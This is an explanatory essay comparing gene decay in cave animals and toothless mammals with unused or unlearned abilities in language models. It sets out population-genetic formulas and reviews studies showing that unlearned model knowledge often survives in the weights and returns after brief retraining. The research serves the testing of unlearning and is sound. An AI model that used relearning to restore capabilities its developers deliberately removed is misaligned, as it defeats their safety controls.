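# Unused genes and unused AI capabilities: decay, redundancy and recovery after unlearning

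## What is being compared, and how would one tell a lost ability from a hidden one?

A gene is a stretch of DNA that holds the instructions for a working product, usually a protein. While that product helps its carriers survive and reproduce, natural selection keeps removing damaged versions of the gene. Once the product no longer matters, selection stops removing them, and the gene tends to decay over many generations. AI models can also have abilities that nobody uses any more, or that their developers have trained them not to show. It is far from clear whether such an ability decays as an unused gene does, or stays in the model and can come back. The comparison is only an analogy, which holds better in some respects than in others, and no established theory connects the two fields.

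The Mexican tetra, *Astyanax mexicanus*, is a small freshwater fish with two forms. The river form has ordinary eyes, while the cave form, known from 33 caves in northeastern Mexico, is typically blind and pale. But in *Contrasting Gene Decay in Subterranean Vertebrates*, Policarpo, Fumey and colleagues (2020) found only one broken gene among 85 vision genes in a fish from the Pachón cave. The cave populations are probably young, between 20,000 and 200,000 years old, and in *The nature and distribution of putative non-functional alleles*, Policarpo, Legendre and colleagues (2024) think this is why so few genes have broken. Scientific American reported that when Richard Borowsky of New York University mated blind fish from different caves, some of the young had small working eyes that could follow moving stripes. Different genes had broken in different caves, so each parent could supply working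 copies of genes that were broken in the other. According to Science News' *Seeing Again*, this works only when the parents come from separate caves.

The AI case comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They trained Llama 3, a language model from Meta with eight billion adjustable numbers, to lose facts it had learned from ordinary text, including the years of major twentieth-century events. Its accuracy on questions about those facts dropped. They then trained it briefly on some of the lost facts and tested it on others that could not be worked out from the first batch. Its accuracy on these recovered to at least 88 per cent of what the original model reached after the same extra training.

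Someone who looked only at performance would have recorded a loss in both cases. Most of what the ability needs was still in place.

### Genes in a population

A mutation is a heritable change in DNA. Mutations arise mostly as copying errors, whether or not they would be useful. A loss-of-function mutation stops a gene from producing a working product, and a gene copy with one or more of these mutations is a pseudogene. Selection and drift can then change how common that version of the gene is in the population. Selection does so when carriers of a version leave more or fewer offspring than others. Drift is change by chance, which happens because each generation inherits only a finite sample of the previous generation's gene copies. A version reaches fixation when every copy of the gene in the population is of that version.

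The one broken vision gene in the Pachón cavefish, *pde6b*, is missing eleven DNA letters, but not every fish carries the broken version. Each fish has two copies of the gene. Among nine Pachón fish, Policarpo and colleagues found four with two broken copies, four with one and one with none, so 12 of the 18 copies were broken. In the Molino cave, a broken version of the body-clock gene *per2* had reached fixation, meaning that every copy in the fish sampled was broken. A claim that the cavefish has lost a gene is therefore a claim about how common the broken version is in a population, and it may not hold for every fish.

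Relaxed selection is the weakening or end of the selection that kept a gene or trait working, usually after a change of environment. Darkness, for example, relaxes selection on eyesight. In *Relaxed selection in the wild*, Lahti, Johnson and colleagues point out that removing one source of selection leaves all the others acting, so nobody can predict what will happen to the eye from the darkness alone. If a gene has a second function, selection may still maintain it.

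### Weights in a network

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For a language model the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that in fact came next. The gradient of the loss tells, for every weight, which way and how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew. One gradient step moves all the weights a little the other way:

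new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Pretraining repeats this step over a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a smaller, narrower set of data. The weights change only during training steps, so a stored model, unlike a gene, does not mutate.

Unlearning is further training or editing meant to remove chosen knowledge or abilities, the forget set, while keeping the rest, the retain set. One common recipe, gradient difference, turns the usual aim around for half of the data. It minimises

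−(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

so the model gets worse at the first and stays good at the second, with α setting the balance. Other methods scramble the model's internal signals on the forbidden topic, or teach it to decline. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort the methods by intention: some aim to take the knowledge out of the model, while others accept that it may still be inside and only control what comes out. An intention to remove is no evidence of removal, though, and the same survey discusses findings that many removal methods work like suppression.

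### Four states, and why questions alone cannot separate them

A capability here means a kind of task that a model can do, whether or not it does it when ordinarily asked. It can be in one of four states. An expressed capability shows in ordinary use. A latent capability does not show, but training can restore it with far less effort than learning it from scratch. A degraded capability has lost part of its basis in the weights, and its recovery is slow or incomplete. An erased capability takes as much training to restore as a comparable model that never had it would need to learn it. There is no natural boundary between latent and degraded, so any cut-off is a convention.

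Cavefish roughly illustrate the range. Pachón fish look close to latent. *Convergent Evolution in Amblyopsid Cavefishes* reports that 40 per cent of the light-related genes examined in an older North American lineage are pseudogenes, so that lineage looks degraded at best. Counting broken genes can also overstate the loss. The Chinese surface fish *Sinocyclocheilus grahami* has large working eyes despite a number of broken vision genes, because an ancestor doubled its whole genome and left spare copies.

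A model in any of the last three states fails the same test questions. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) tested whether questions could still distinguish these states, using models whose internal state was fixed in advance. Kaleem taught two small language models (124 million and 596 million weights) the birth cities of 108 invented people and chose 48 of the people as the forget set. One version of each model kept everything it had learned. Another was trained again from the same base model without ever seeing the 48. Others went through unlearning with their lower layers frozen, so those layers computed exactly what they had before and still encoded the cities.

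The frozen-layer models and the never-taught model did equally badly when asked for the birth cities. Their answers, even to reworded questions, distinguished the two kinds of model with a score of 0.51 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Kaleem then trained each model on half of the 48 people and tested it on the other half. This relearning test distinguished them with a score of 0.65 to 0.80. Only one never-taught run went through the relearning test, so we don't know how much such runs vary.

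Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) give a stronger demonstration in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They pretrained one model on English and Korean and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities on text in both languages until the outputs hardly differed. When they trained both models on Korean text for up to 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model picked up Korean much faster than the oracle. A third model, which had started from random weights and been trained to reproduce the same outputs, was about as slow as the oracle. The same happened with multiplication and division in place of Korean. The models were small, but size does not affect the logical point that two models can give nearly the same outputs and still differ in what a little training will bring back.

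### The never-learned yardstick

One way to tell a lost ability from a hidden one is to measure how much training it takes to get the ability back, as researchers have done for some time. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes "relearn time", the number of passes through the forgotten data that an unlearned model needs to regain its original accuracy, and a refinement, the Anamnesis Index, that allows a margin around that accuracy. Deeb and Roger object that, from the number of steps alone, nobody can say whether a fact came back quickly enough to show that it was hidden all along.

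A comparable model that never learned the material supplies the missing scale. Let C be the training needed to bring the suspect model up to some fixed score, and C₀ the training that the never-taught model needs to reach the same score with the same data and settings. If C/C₀ is far below 1, the capability was latent. If it is close to 1, the capability was erased by this measure, and values in between suggest degradation. Where it is easier to fix the amount of training and measure the score, subtraction does the same work. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, define leakage as

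(rise in the unlearned model's score) − (rise in the never-taught model's score)

with both models going through identical further training.

The second term matters because a never-taught model does not stay at zero, so an ability can be erased without its score being zero. In the knowledge graphs that Fazel and colleagues study, which are large webs of linked facts, a model can often infer a missing fact from its neighbours. The never-taught model regains some of the deleted facts this way, and only recovery beyond that counts as a failure to forget. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, a language model trained without the forget set still answers a considerable share of its questions correctly. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025)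 points out that fine-tuning on the retain set alone may also teach a model some of the forget set, which is a problem for relearning tests that do not control for it.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) defines forgetting without this comparison. It calls forgetting reversible if brief retraining brings the model nearly back to its original score, and catastrophic if unlearning has damaged the retained abilities too. This helps detect collateral damage, but because the test compares the retrained model with its own original score, easy material that any model would learn quickly could count as reversibly forgotten even after true erasure. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) does use the right reference. It would reserve the word "unlearning" for a result that nobody can distinguish, within a set tolerance, from a model retrained without the data. However, it leaves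 open whether to compare weights or behaviour, and if behaviour is the measure, the bilingual model that had learned to mimic the oracle would pass.

Retraining a large model from scratch for comparison is usually too expensive. Deeb and Roger avoid this by choosing facts that are independent of one another, so that a model can't learn some of them by training on the others. To test this, they made up random birth years and ran the retraining on a model that had never seen them. The model answered at most 31.2 per cent of the held-out questions correctly, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. The method suits separate facts, but they acknowledge that it is hard to find independent parts of a skill such as programming.

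Slow relearning can mislead too, since some methods aim to make fine-tuning harder and may slow recovery without removing anything. An unlearned model can even relearn more slowly than a model that was never taught the material learns it. In a test on image generators, *UNO* (2025) reports that every unlearned model trained on handwritten digits regained less of the forgotten class than the never-taught model learned, and that every one trained on celebrity faces regained more. Each result comes from a single run, so the difference is more a reason for caution than a finding about digits or faces. Fast recovery is good evidence that something remains, but slow recovery is weaker evidence that nothing does, because another way of retraining might have worked.

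### Which part of one field answers to which part of the other

The two fields came to these questions separately. Darwin noticed that useless traits often persist, and his contemporary George Romanes argued that they decay once selection ceases or turns against them. Machine unlearning grew largely out of privacy law and the cost of retraining a model whenever someone asks for their data to be deleted. Some recent work connects evolution and machine learning. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, treats natural selection as a learning algorithm, with the connections that regulate genes as its parameters and past selection as its training data. He examines why some solutions carry over to new conditions but not how unused ones decay, so the table below goes beyond his work. In the table, a "circuit" is a group of weights that together do one job.

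| In genetics | In a neural network | Standing of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | Capability | A guess. A gene has a place in the genome; a capability may be spread over many weights. |
| Mutation | Weight change | Partial. Both alter stored information, but mutations ignore usefulness and gradient steps follow the loss. |
| Selection | Training signal | The best supported. Frank makes this match, though for generalisation. |
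| Generation | Training step | A guess. A generation sorts many genomes; a step changes one set of weights. |
| Gene copy | Duplicate circuit | A guess. Sequencing reveals gene copies; spare circuits need experiments to find. |

Drift and fixation have no row, since a single trained model is not a population.

The question about unused abilities divides into three. The first is whether disuse causes decay. Mutation never stops in a living population, so disuse alone can leave a gene damaged. A network's weights stay the same unless something changes them, so the question only makes sense for a model that is still in training. The second is whether redundancy, meaning that two or more components can do the same job, preserves function. The large-eyed *Sinocyclocheilus* suggests that redundancy can maintain an ability while single genes fail. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained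 networks have this kind of redundancy.

The two opening cases are less alike than they look, because the restored abilities came from different sources. Borowsky's fish regained their sight through DNA from another population. Such a cross fails when both populations have the same fault. *Development of the Astyanax mexicanus circadian clock and non-visual light responses* reports that the young of Pachón and Molino parents are as albino as their parents, because the same pigment gene has mutated in both caves. Deeb and Roger's model was not combined with another model, so the answers that the retraining did not supply must have come from its own weights.

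## How does selection keep a gene working, and how fast does it decay without selection?

Mutation damages genes whether or not they are used. Simple arithmetic gives the share of a gene's copies that are damaged while selection keeps removing damaged ones, and how long the gene is likely to last once selection stops.

### The balance between mutation and selection

The simplest case is a haploid organism, which has only one copy of each gene. Suppose that in every generation mutation damages a fraction u of the working copies, and that an individual with a damaged copy leaves 1 − s offspring for every one that an undamaged individual leaves. The number s is the severity of the damage: 1 is lethal, and 0.01 means one per cent fewer offspring. If a fraction q of the population has the damaged version, then

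mean fitness = 1 − sq

where fitness is the number of offspring relative to an undamaged individual. Selection increases the share of working copies, because their carriers do better than the average, while mutation reduces it:

new share of working copies = old share × (1 − u) / (1 − sq)

The share stops changing when the two effects cancel, which happens when sq = u. So at the balance

q = u/s and mean fitness = 1 − u

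The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane reached this result in 1937, in a paper reprinted in *Selected Genetic Papers* (1990). Surprisingly, the mean fitness does not depend on s. For example, mutation breaks one fish gene in 0.78 of every million copies per generation (a real estimate, explained below). For simplicity, this example treats the fish as haploid. If a broken copy reduced its carrier's offspring by a tenth, about 8 copies in a million would be broken at any time. If it reduced them by a thousandth, about 780 would be. The population loses 0.78 millionths of its fitness in both cases, because milder damage harms each carrier less but has more carriers. The calculation follows only the working copies, so the result also holds when there are many damaged versions of different severity. *Phenotypic Mutation Rates and the Abundance of Abnormal Proteins in Yeast* also describes this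 generalisation.

The balance exists only while s is larger than u. As s falls to u, the damaged share rises to 1 and selection no longer maintains the gene. Even a tiny advantage is therefore enough to maintain a gene in a very large population, as long as it exceeds u, but drift can outweigh such weak selection in a small one.

Most animals are diploid, with two copies of each gene. If one damaged copy does half as much harm as two, the loss of fitness per gene doubles to 2u. If the harm appears only when both copies are damaged, the loss is u again, because each death removes two damaged copies.

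For a whole genome, the losses from separate genes multiply. Let U be the average number of new harmful mutations per individual per generation. Then

mean fitness = e^(−U)

This is also the chance that an offspring has no new harmful mutation, if such mutations occur independently. The mutation load, the share of fitness that a population loses because harmful mutations keep arising, is 1 − e^(−U). *Does Mutation Rate Depend on Itself?* notes that the formula holds for both sexual and asexual populations, provided that the effects of different mutations do not interact.

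### Can a population afford so many genetic deaths?

In *Our load of mutations* (1950), the geneticist Hermann Muller measured this loss in genetic deaths. A genetic death is the death, or failure to reproduce, by which selection removes a harmful mutation from a population. In haploids, each new harmful mutation causes one genetic death on average. A lethal mutation kills its first carrier. A mutation that reduces fitness by one per cent passes through about a hundred carriers before it disappears, and each carrier has an extra one-in-a-hundred chance of leaving no offspring.

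*Mutation load under additive fitness effects* uses an estimate for U of 2.2 new harmful mutations per person per generation. Mean fitness would then be e^(−2.2), or about 0.11, so 89 per cent of offspring would have to die without contributing to the next generation. Each adult would need about nine offspring for one to survive, or about 18 per woman. Human populations do not reproduce at that rate and have not died out, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

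One candidate is the assumption that mutations act independently. If a tenth harmful mutation does more damage than the first, most deaths will be among individuals who already have many. Each death then removes several mutations at once, so the population needs fewer deaths to remove mutations as fast as new ones arise. John Maynard Smith argued similarly that one death can help several beneficial mutations spread. But *Substitution load revisited* (Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel, 2025) points out that in his model, the less fit half of the population died in every generation and the other half could always produce enough offspring to replace them. It is therefore unclear how much of his result came from interaction between mutations and how much from unlimited reproduction.

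A more damaging criticism is that the load compares the average individual with one who has no harmful mutations. Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020), in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, show that no such person will ever exist. They assume that 5 per cent of the human genome has a function and that each harmful mutation reduces fitness by one per cent. The chance that a given person has no harmful mutations is then about e^(−320). Such a person would be 4.95 times as fit as the average, but the fittest person likely to occur among a billion would be only 1.56 times as fit as the average. Natural selection works on differences between individuals who exist, and these are much smaller than the load suggests.

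Estimates of how much working DNA selection could maintain depend on whether the average person is compared with an ideal person, who has no harmful mutations, or with the fittest person likely to exist. Dan Graur used the ideal person to argue that only a small part of the human genome can be functional, since otherwise people would need impossibly many children. If a quarter of the genome were functional, the ideal person would be about 3,000 times as fit as the average, while the fittest person likely to exist would be 2.72 times as fit. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues conclude that mutation load does not set a very strict limit on how much of the genome can be functional. They do not claim that a large part of it is, and comparisons between species suggest 3 to 15 per cent.

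Muller's counting argument still partly holds, because parents can't produce unlimited offspring. Selective deaths have to come from the surplus a population can produce beyond what keeps its numbers constant, which Matheson and colleagues call its reproductive excess. They studied the spread of beneficial versions of genes, for which Haldane had guessed that at most 10 per cent of deaths could be selective. In data on 517 genotypes of thale cress, a small weed, the proportion was much higher in all eight environments where the plants were grown. These were not natural conditions, so the figures can't be applied to wild populations, but they make Haldane's 10 per cent a poor basis for any general limit.

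### Taking most of the selection away from mice

If selection constantly removes harmful mutations, fitness should fall when selection stops. Chebib, Jonas and colleagues tested this in mice in *An estimate of fitness reduction from mutation accumulation in a mammal* (2024). They began with one brother and sister from a strain inbred for several hundred generations, so there was very little genetic variation at the start. From this pair they founded 55 separate lines and bred each by mating brothers with sisters for 21 generations, choosing the parents at random. With so few parents, chance largely determines which mutations survive, and all but the most harmful can become established.

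Laboratory mice may also change because their food, cages or microbes change. To separate these effects from genetic decay, the team froze embryos from the third generation. When the mutation lines reached generation 16, the team thawed the embryos, implanted them in foster mothers and bred 20 control lines from them. They then compared 2,030 mice from the mutation lines with 1,132 controls born in the same months.

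Litter size in the mutation lines rose by 13.5 per cent over the experiment, but it was 3.6 per cent smaller than in the controls living alongside them, a loss of about 0.22 per cent per generation over 16 generations. Without the controls, mutations would have appeared to increase litter size. The confidence interval runs from a loss of about 0.7 per cent per generation to beyond zero, so the experiment doesn't establish that mutations reduced litter size. The evidence is firmer for body weight and tail length, which were both lower than in the controls, with intervals that exclude zero.

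Chebib and colleagues also estimated the effect on people, for whom living conditions and medicine have weakened some kinds of selection. The human mutation rate is somewhat less than twice that of mice, which suggests a fitness loss of about 0.38 per cent per generation, or 3 per cent over 200 years. They expect the real figure to be well below this, because inbreeding in the mice exposed harmful mutations that a second, working copy would normally mask, and because some selection continues in every human population. But the mice lived in comfortable cages, and nobody knows whether the same mutations would do more harm in the wild.

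Even a little selection seems to prevent most of this decay. Chebib and colleagues cite experiments on the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* in which fitness fell by about 0.1 per cent per generation in the smallest lines, but hardly at all in populations of ten worms. Most of the lost fitness must have come from a few very harmful mutations, which selection can remove even from a tiny population.

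### Why an unused gene decays exponentially

Unlike the mice, which still needed their genes, a fish in a dark cave no longer needs the genes that serve only its eyes. A mutation that breaks one of them is therefore neutral, meaning that it doesn't change how many offspring the fish has. The loss of an unused function through such mutations is called mutation accumulation, and its speed is easy to calculate.

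Let m be the loss-of-function rate, the chance per generation that mutation breaks a given copy of the gene. A population of N diploid fish has 2N copies, so 2N × m newly broken copies appear in each generation. Most of them will disappear by chance. If the population lasts long enough, however, all the copies in some future generation will descend from a single copy alive today. Without selection every copy has the same chance of being that ancestor, namely 1/(2N). The rate at which broken versions arise that will eventually reach fixation is therefore

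2N × m × 1/(2N) = m

Without selection, the rate at which a gene decays doesn't depend on population size. A large population produces more broken copies than a small one, but each has a proportionately smaller chance of spreading to the whole population.

Population size does affect how long a mutation takes to spread. A neutral mutation that reaches fixation takes about 4N generations on average, or 4,000 generations in a population of 1,000 fish. That is short compared with the average wait for such a mutation to arise, which is 1/m generations, here more than a million. The simple formula holds only when N is far smaller than 1/m.

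The gene then has a chance of 1 − m of remaining intact through each generation, and over t generations

chance that the gene is still intact = (1 − m)^t ≈ e^(−mt)

An unused gene follows the same law as a radioactive atom, so it has a half-life, equal to ln 2 / m. A gene that has survived a million generations of disuse is no more likely to break in the next generation than a gene that has just gone out of use.

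### Nineteen broken genes in a blind Cuban fish

Policarpo and colleagues applied this law to *Lucifuga dentata*, an eyeless, unpigmented fish from caves in Cuba. They retrieved 76 of its vision genes in full, and 19 of these were broken. They needed m to turn that count into a date.

They counted only damage that is easy to recognise in a DNA sequence. A cell reads a gene in groups of three letters, so inserting or deleting one or two letters garbles everything that follows, which is called a frameshift. A mutation can also create a premature stop signal, destroy the normal start or stop signal, or spoil a site where the cell splices the gene's message together. By their estimates all these kinds of damage together arise at 0.0716 times the rate of single-letter mutations per site. They took that rate to be one in 100 million per generation, and the average vision gene is 1,091 letters long:

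m = 0.0716 × 1,091 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 0.78 × 10⁻⁶ per generation

The half-life of such a gene is 0.693 / (0.78 × 10⁻⁶), or about 890,000 generations. In *L. dentata* 57 of the 76 genes, exactly three quarters, were still intact. Setting e^(−mt) equal to 57/76 and solving for t gives

t = (1/m) × ln(76/57) ≈ 368,000 generations

Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain. Any period from about 274,000 to 481,000 generations has a more than 5 per cent chance of producing exactly 19 broken genes. Simulations with varying gene lengths and populations of 100 to 1,000 fish gave nearly the same result.

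The calculation assumes that all 76 genes were free to decay, which Policarpo and colleagues checked against the distribution of damage. They found 22 loss-of-function mutations, with one in each of 16 genes, two in each of three genes, and none in the other 57. This is very close to what their formula predicts if 22 mutations fall at random on 76 genes, which is about 17 genes with one, two with two and 57 with none. If only the 19 broken genes had been free to decay, about six of them should have escaped damage and another six should have had two or more mutations. The best fit required at least 60 free genes. If only 50 were free, the date would move back to about 611,000 generations ago.

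Other genes in the same fish serve as a control because they went through the same number of generations. None of the 36 body-clock genes was broken, and only eight of the 237 pigmentation genes were, barely more than the six of 230 in a related surface fish. If these genes had decayed as much as the vision genes, about nine clock genes and 59 pigmentation genes would be broken. Many of them have functions outside the eyes and skin, so darkness did not remove selection on them. The related cavefish *Lucifuga gibarensis*, which still has small working eyes, has only five broken vision genes, and the pattern of damage suggests that only about 15 were free to decay.

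The mutation rate is a weaker point. Policarpo and colleagues borrowed it from humans, and two estimates from cichlid fishes are 0.35 and 6.6 times the human figure. The lower rate would put the date at about a million generations ago, and the higher rate at only 56,000. Undetected damage, such as disabling mutations outside the coding sequence, is less of a problem for the date because the calculation leaves it out of both the count of broken genes and the rate m. It does mean that the true half-life of a working gene is shorter than 890,000 generations.

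### Few broken genes, or many breaks in each

The number of broken genes and the number of separate mutations in each one both help estimate how long the genes have gone without selection. The number of broken genes can't exceed the number that are free to decay, but a broken gene can keep collecting mutations because it has no function left for selection to protect.

| Animal | Broken vision genes | Most loss-of-function mutations in one gene |
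|---|---|---|
| *Astyanax mexicanus*, Pachón cave (blind) | 1 of 85 | 1 |
| *Lucifuga gibarensis* (small eyes) | 5 of 76 | 2 |
| *Lucifuga dentata* (blind) | 19 of 76 | 2 |
| Cape golden mole (eyes under the skin) | 18 of 65 | 28 |

The golden mole and the fish *L. dentata* have lost similar shares of their vision genes, yet two of the mole's genes carry 28 loss-of-function mutations each. In the star-nosed mole, which often leaves its burrow, only seven vision genes are broken, but one of them has 54 such mutations. These mammals probably went underground about 25 million years ago. At the fish's mutation rate and four years per generation, that is seven half-lives for a gene not under selection, so fewer than one such gene in a hundred would still be intact. Most of the golden mole's vision genes are intact, so selection must have preserved them while others decayed. Counting only the broken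 genes would therefore make it seem that the golden mole and the fish had been in the dark for about as long.

*Astyanax* is at the opposite end, with only one broken gene out of 85. The same formula gives roughly 15,000 generations, although a single event is far too few to establish a date. In the later survey of 47 genomes from four caves, Policarpo and colleagues found small loss-of-function mutations in four vision genes, none of which had reached a frequency of 100 per cent in any cave. They also found two larger deletions in genes for light-sensitive proteins used outside normal vision, one of which had reached 100 per cent in two caves. This fits the young age of the cave populations, in which some broken versions are common but few have had time to replace the working ones.

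The fish are nevertheless blind, so an eye can degenerate long before the genes specific to it have decayed. Selection may have favoured the loss of the eye, which would make the loss much faster than if selection had only stopped maintaining the eye.

The Ozark cavefish, *Troglichthys rosae*, is one of the older North American cavefish and has lost 48 per cent of the light-related genes examined. Using the same method, *Convergent Evolution in Amblyopsid Cavefishes* estimates that it moved into caves about 750,000 generations ago. A generation may last three to fifteen years, which gives a range of 2.25 to 11.3 million years. The upper part of this range would contradict the 2020 suggestion by Policarpo and colleagues that blind fish can't thrive in caves for more than a few million years.

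### Silent changes as a second clock

Biologists can also detect the end of selection in genes that have not broken. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and the genetic code has several spellings for most of them. Some single-letter changes in a gene therefore alter the protein, while others, the silent ones, leave it as it was. The ratio dN/dS compares the two:

dN/dS = (protein-altering changes per site where such a change is possible) / (silent changes per site where a silent change is possible)

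Silent changes roughly measure how many mutations have had the chance to accumulate, so the rate of protein-altering changes is divided by the rate of silent ones. DeSalle (2009) explains in *Molecular Tooth Decay* that a ratio below 1 means selection has been removing changes to the protein. Neutral change produces a ratio of 1, and a ratio above 1 suggests that selection has favoured new versions of the protein.

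A lineage whose gene worked for a while and then went out of use should have a ratio somewhere in between, which makes it possible to estimate when the use ended. For the vision genes of *L. dentata* the ratio since its split from *L. gibarensis* was 0.50, compared with 0.27 in *L. gibarensis*, where most of these genes are still in use. If the ratio was 0.27 before selection ended and 1 afterwards, then

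share of time without selection = (0.50 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) ≈ 0.32

The same team estimated that the two species separated about 4.1 million years ago, so selection ended about 1.3 million years ago. A second method based on dN/dS gave 1.5 million years. A third, which scored how harmful each protein change was likely to be, gave 1.4 million.

The count of broken genes gives 368,000 generations, or about 1.5 million years at four years per generation. The generation time of *L. dentata* is unknown, but Policarpo and colleagues considered four years realistic for such a long-lived fish and noted that the estimates would agree if it were right. At two years per generation, the count would give about 740,000 years. The three other dates all depend on the assumption that the *Lucifuga* lineage split from a surface relative 80 million years ago, so their agreement with one another is weaker evidence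 than it seems. They also all depend on the assumption that selection ended suddenly, when it may have ended gradually.

The scoring method is also useful for *Astyanax*, which has too few changes for a reliable dN/dS. In the Pachón fish, the changes in vision proteins were about as harmful as random mutations would be, whereas in surface fish selection had removed the most harmful ones. Selection on these genes has probably already relaxed in the Pachón fish, even though nearly all of the genes are intact.

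### Enamel and its gene

Evidence from teeth can be checked against fossils, which is rarely possible with eyes. The gene *ENAM* holds the instructions for enamelin, a protein that helps build tooth enamel. Mice without a working copy have no true enamel but are otherwise normal, so the gene has little other function. In *Molecular Decay of the Tooth Gene Enamelin (ENAM)*, Meredith, Gatesy and colleagues (2009) sequenced most of the gene in 20 mammal species that have no teeth or no enamel, including pangolins, anteaters, sloths, armadillos, baleen whales and the aardvark. They compared these sequences with those of 29 other species.

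All 20 had premature stop signals in the gene, and 17 also had frameshifts. No species with enamelled teeth had a frameshift. The dN/dS ratio was 0.51 on the branches of the family tree where animals had enamel, and 1.02 on those where the gene was already broken. It was 0.83 on branches where enamel had been lost but the sequence showed no damage yet, as expected if selection ended some time before the first visible break.

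The aardvark's ancestors separated from their closest living relatives about 75.1 million years ago, and the ratio over the whole period since then is 0.75. The gene therefore spent (0.75 − 0.51) / (1.02 − 0.51), or 47 per cent, of that time without selection, which means selection on it ended about 35.3 million years ago. If silent changes accumulated more slowly while the gene still worked, the date is 28.8 million years ago. The oldest known aardvark fossils, from 19 million years ago, already lack enamel, which is consistent with either date. For pangolins the method gives 54.9 to 59.4 million years ago, and the oldest definite pangolin, from about 47 million years ago, had no teeth. Fossils of enamelled aardvarks or pangolins from well after these dates would count against the method, but none have been found. An enamelless fossil from close to the predicted dates would be stronger support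 than the existing fossils.

Baleen whales illustrate how long a gene can stay intact after selection ends. Fossils suggest that their common ancestor was already toothless, and the gene's dN/dS ratio among living species is consistent with no selection. Yet Meredith and colleagues found no frameshift or stop signal shared by all five species they sampled. The simplest explanation is that the ancestor inherited an intact but unused gene, which then broke separately in different descendants. Whales also accumulate mutations slowly, perhaps partly because their generations are long. Their neutral rate, estimated from this gene, is about 0.33 changes per thousand sites per million years, compared with a mammalian average of 2.2.

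### A trait that needs many genes

Enamel and eyes depend on more than one gene. Suppose that a trait needs n genes, that none of them has any other use, and that each breaks at the same rate m. All n are still intact after t generations with a probability of

e^(−mt) × e^(−mt) × … (n times) = e^(−nmt)

The fully intact state therefore disappears n times as fast as a single gene. For the 76 vision genes of *L. dentata*, its half-life would be 890,000 / 76, or about 11,700 generations. By then, fewer than one gene in the set has broken on average. After 368,000 generations, the chance that all 76 remain intact is below one in a billion, although three quarters of the individual genes still are. A lineage can therefore lose the complete set of genes for an eye fairly early but keep most of them for a very long time. Restoring the trait also gets harder as more genes break, even while each broken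 gene is still within the time limit for repair.

A trait can persist after some of the genes behind it have broken. *L. gibarensis*, for example, has working eyes despite five broken vision genes. How many genes can break before the trait is lost depends on what each gene contributes and whether another can perform the same function.

Counting n is also difficult, because it should include only genes with no other use. Lahti and colleagues describe California ground squirrels near Lake Tahoe that have lived without dangerous snakes for an estimated 70,000 years. These squirrels have lost nearly all their resistance to rattlesnake venom, but they still recognise a rattlesnake and throw sand at it. Arctic ground squirrels, after about three million years without snakes, have neither the resistance nor the recognition. If recognising a snake depends on more genes than neutralising its venom,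 as seems likely, the formula predicts that recognition would disappear first. Recognition plausibly lasted longer because much of the brain machinery behind it is also used to find mates and avoid other predators, so selection continues to maintain it. Lahti and colleagues think such protection is likely for behaviour in general, but say that nobody has yet demonstrated it directly in a natural population.

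## Does an unused capability in a neural network decay by itself?

A neural network that only answers questions does not accumulate copying errors as a gene does. Its weights are a file of numbers that the computer reads without changing, and copies of the file are exact apart from rare hardware faults. After ten years of use, the model can therefore still do everything it could do at first, including things nobody has ever asked it to do. In the terms used for genes, an unused capability in such a network has a loss-of-function rate of zero and an infinite half-life.

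Even during training, a capability can decay only if the training changes the weights that it depends on.

### Adapters leave the original weights alone

Developers often fine-tune a large model through an adapter, a small set of extra weights that work alongside the original ones. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the original weight matrix W₀ stays fixed, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, B and A:

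weights in use = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

Here r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α is a fixed scaling number. If W₀ is 4,096 × 4,096 and r is 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025) confirms that W₀ receives no gradient updates. Removing the adapter therefore restores the original model. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, recommends it partly because many tasks can share the original weights, each with its own adapter.

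Other abilities can still get worse while the adapter is attached. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that adapters often add a few strong directions to a weight matrix that are unlike any of its original ones. When the researchers scaled these directions down after training, the models got much better again at predicting text like their pretraining data and lost very little performance on the new task. The adapter had been interfering with abilities whose weights were intact, so these abilities were latent. However, some developers permanently add the product B × A to W₀, and someone who has only the merged file can't subtract it.

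### Which weights does training move?

In full fine-tuning, any weight can change. Whether practice on one task, B, then damages an ability A that B doesn't use is easiest to work out for a linear model:

prediction = w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The loss is half the squared error, ½(w · x − y)², where y is the correct answer. Its gradient is (w · x − y) × x, so one step of plain gradient descent is

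new w = old w − η × (w · x − y) × x

Each step adds some multiple of the input x to the weights, so the total change from training on task B is a sum of multiples of B's inputs. If the input for ability A is at right angles to all of B's inputs, so that x_A · x_B = 0, the prediction w · x_A doesn't change. For example, if the third number in every input of task B is zero, training on B never changes w₃, and an ability that depends only on w₃ stays intact however many steps the training takes.

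*The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017) gives this result for plain gradient descent and several related methods. According to *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021), the same relation holds for each fully connected layer of a network, even a non-linear one, if x is the input to that layer. But an ability in a deep network is safe only if the right angle holds at every layer.

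If the inputs are not at right angles, the damage depends on the angle. Let x_A and x_B both have length 1, with an angle θ between them. Once the model has learned B's example, its prediction for A has changed by

cos θ × (the correction that B needed)

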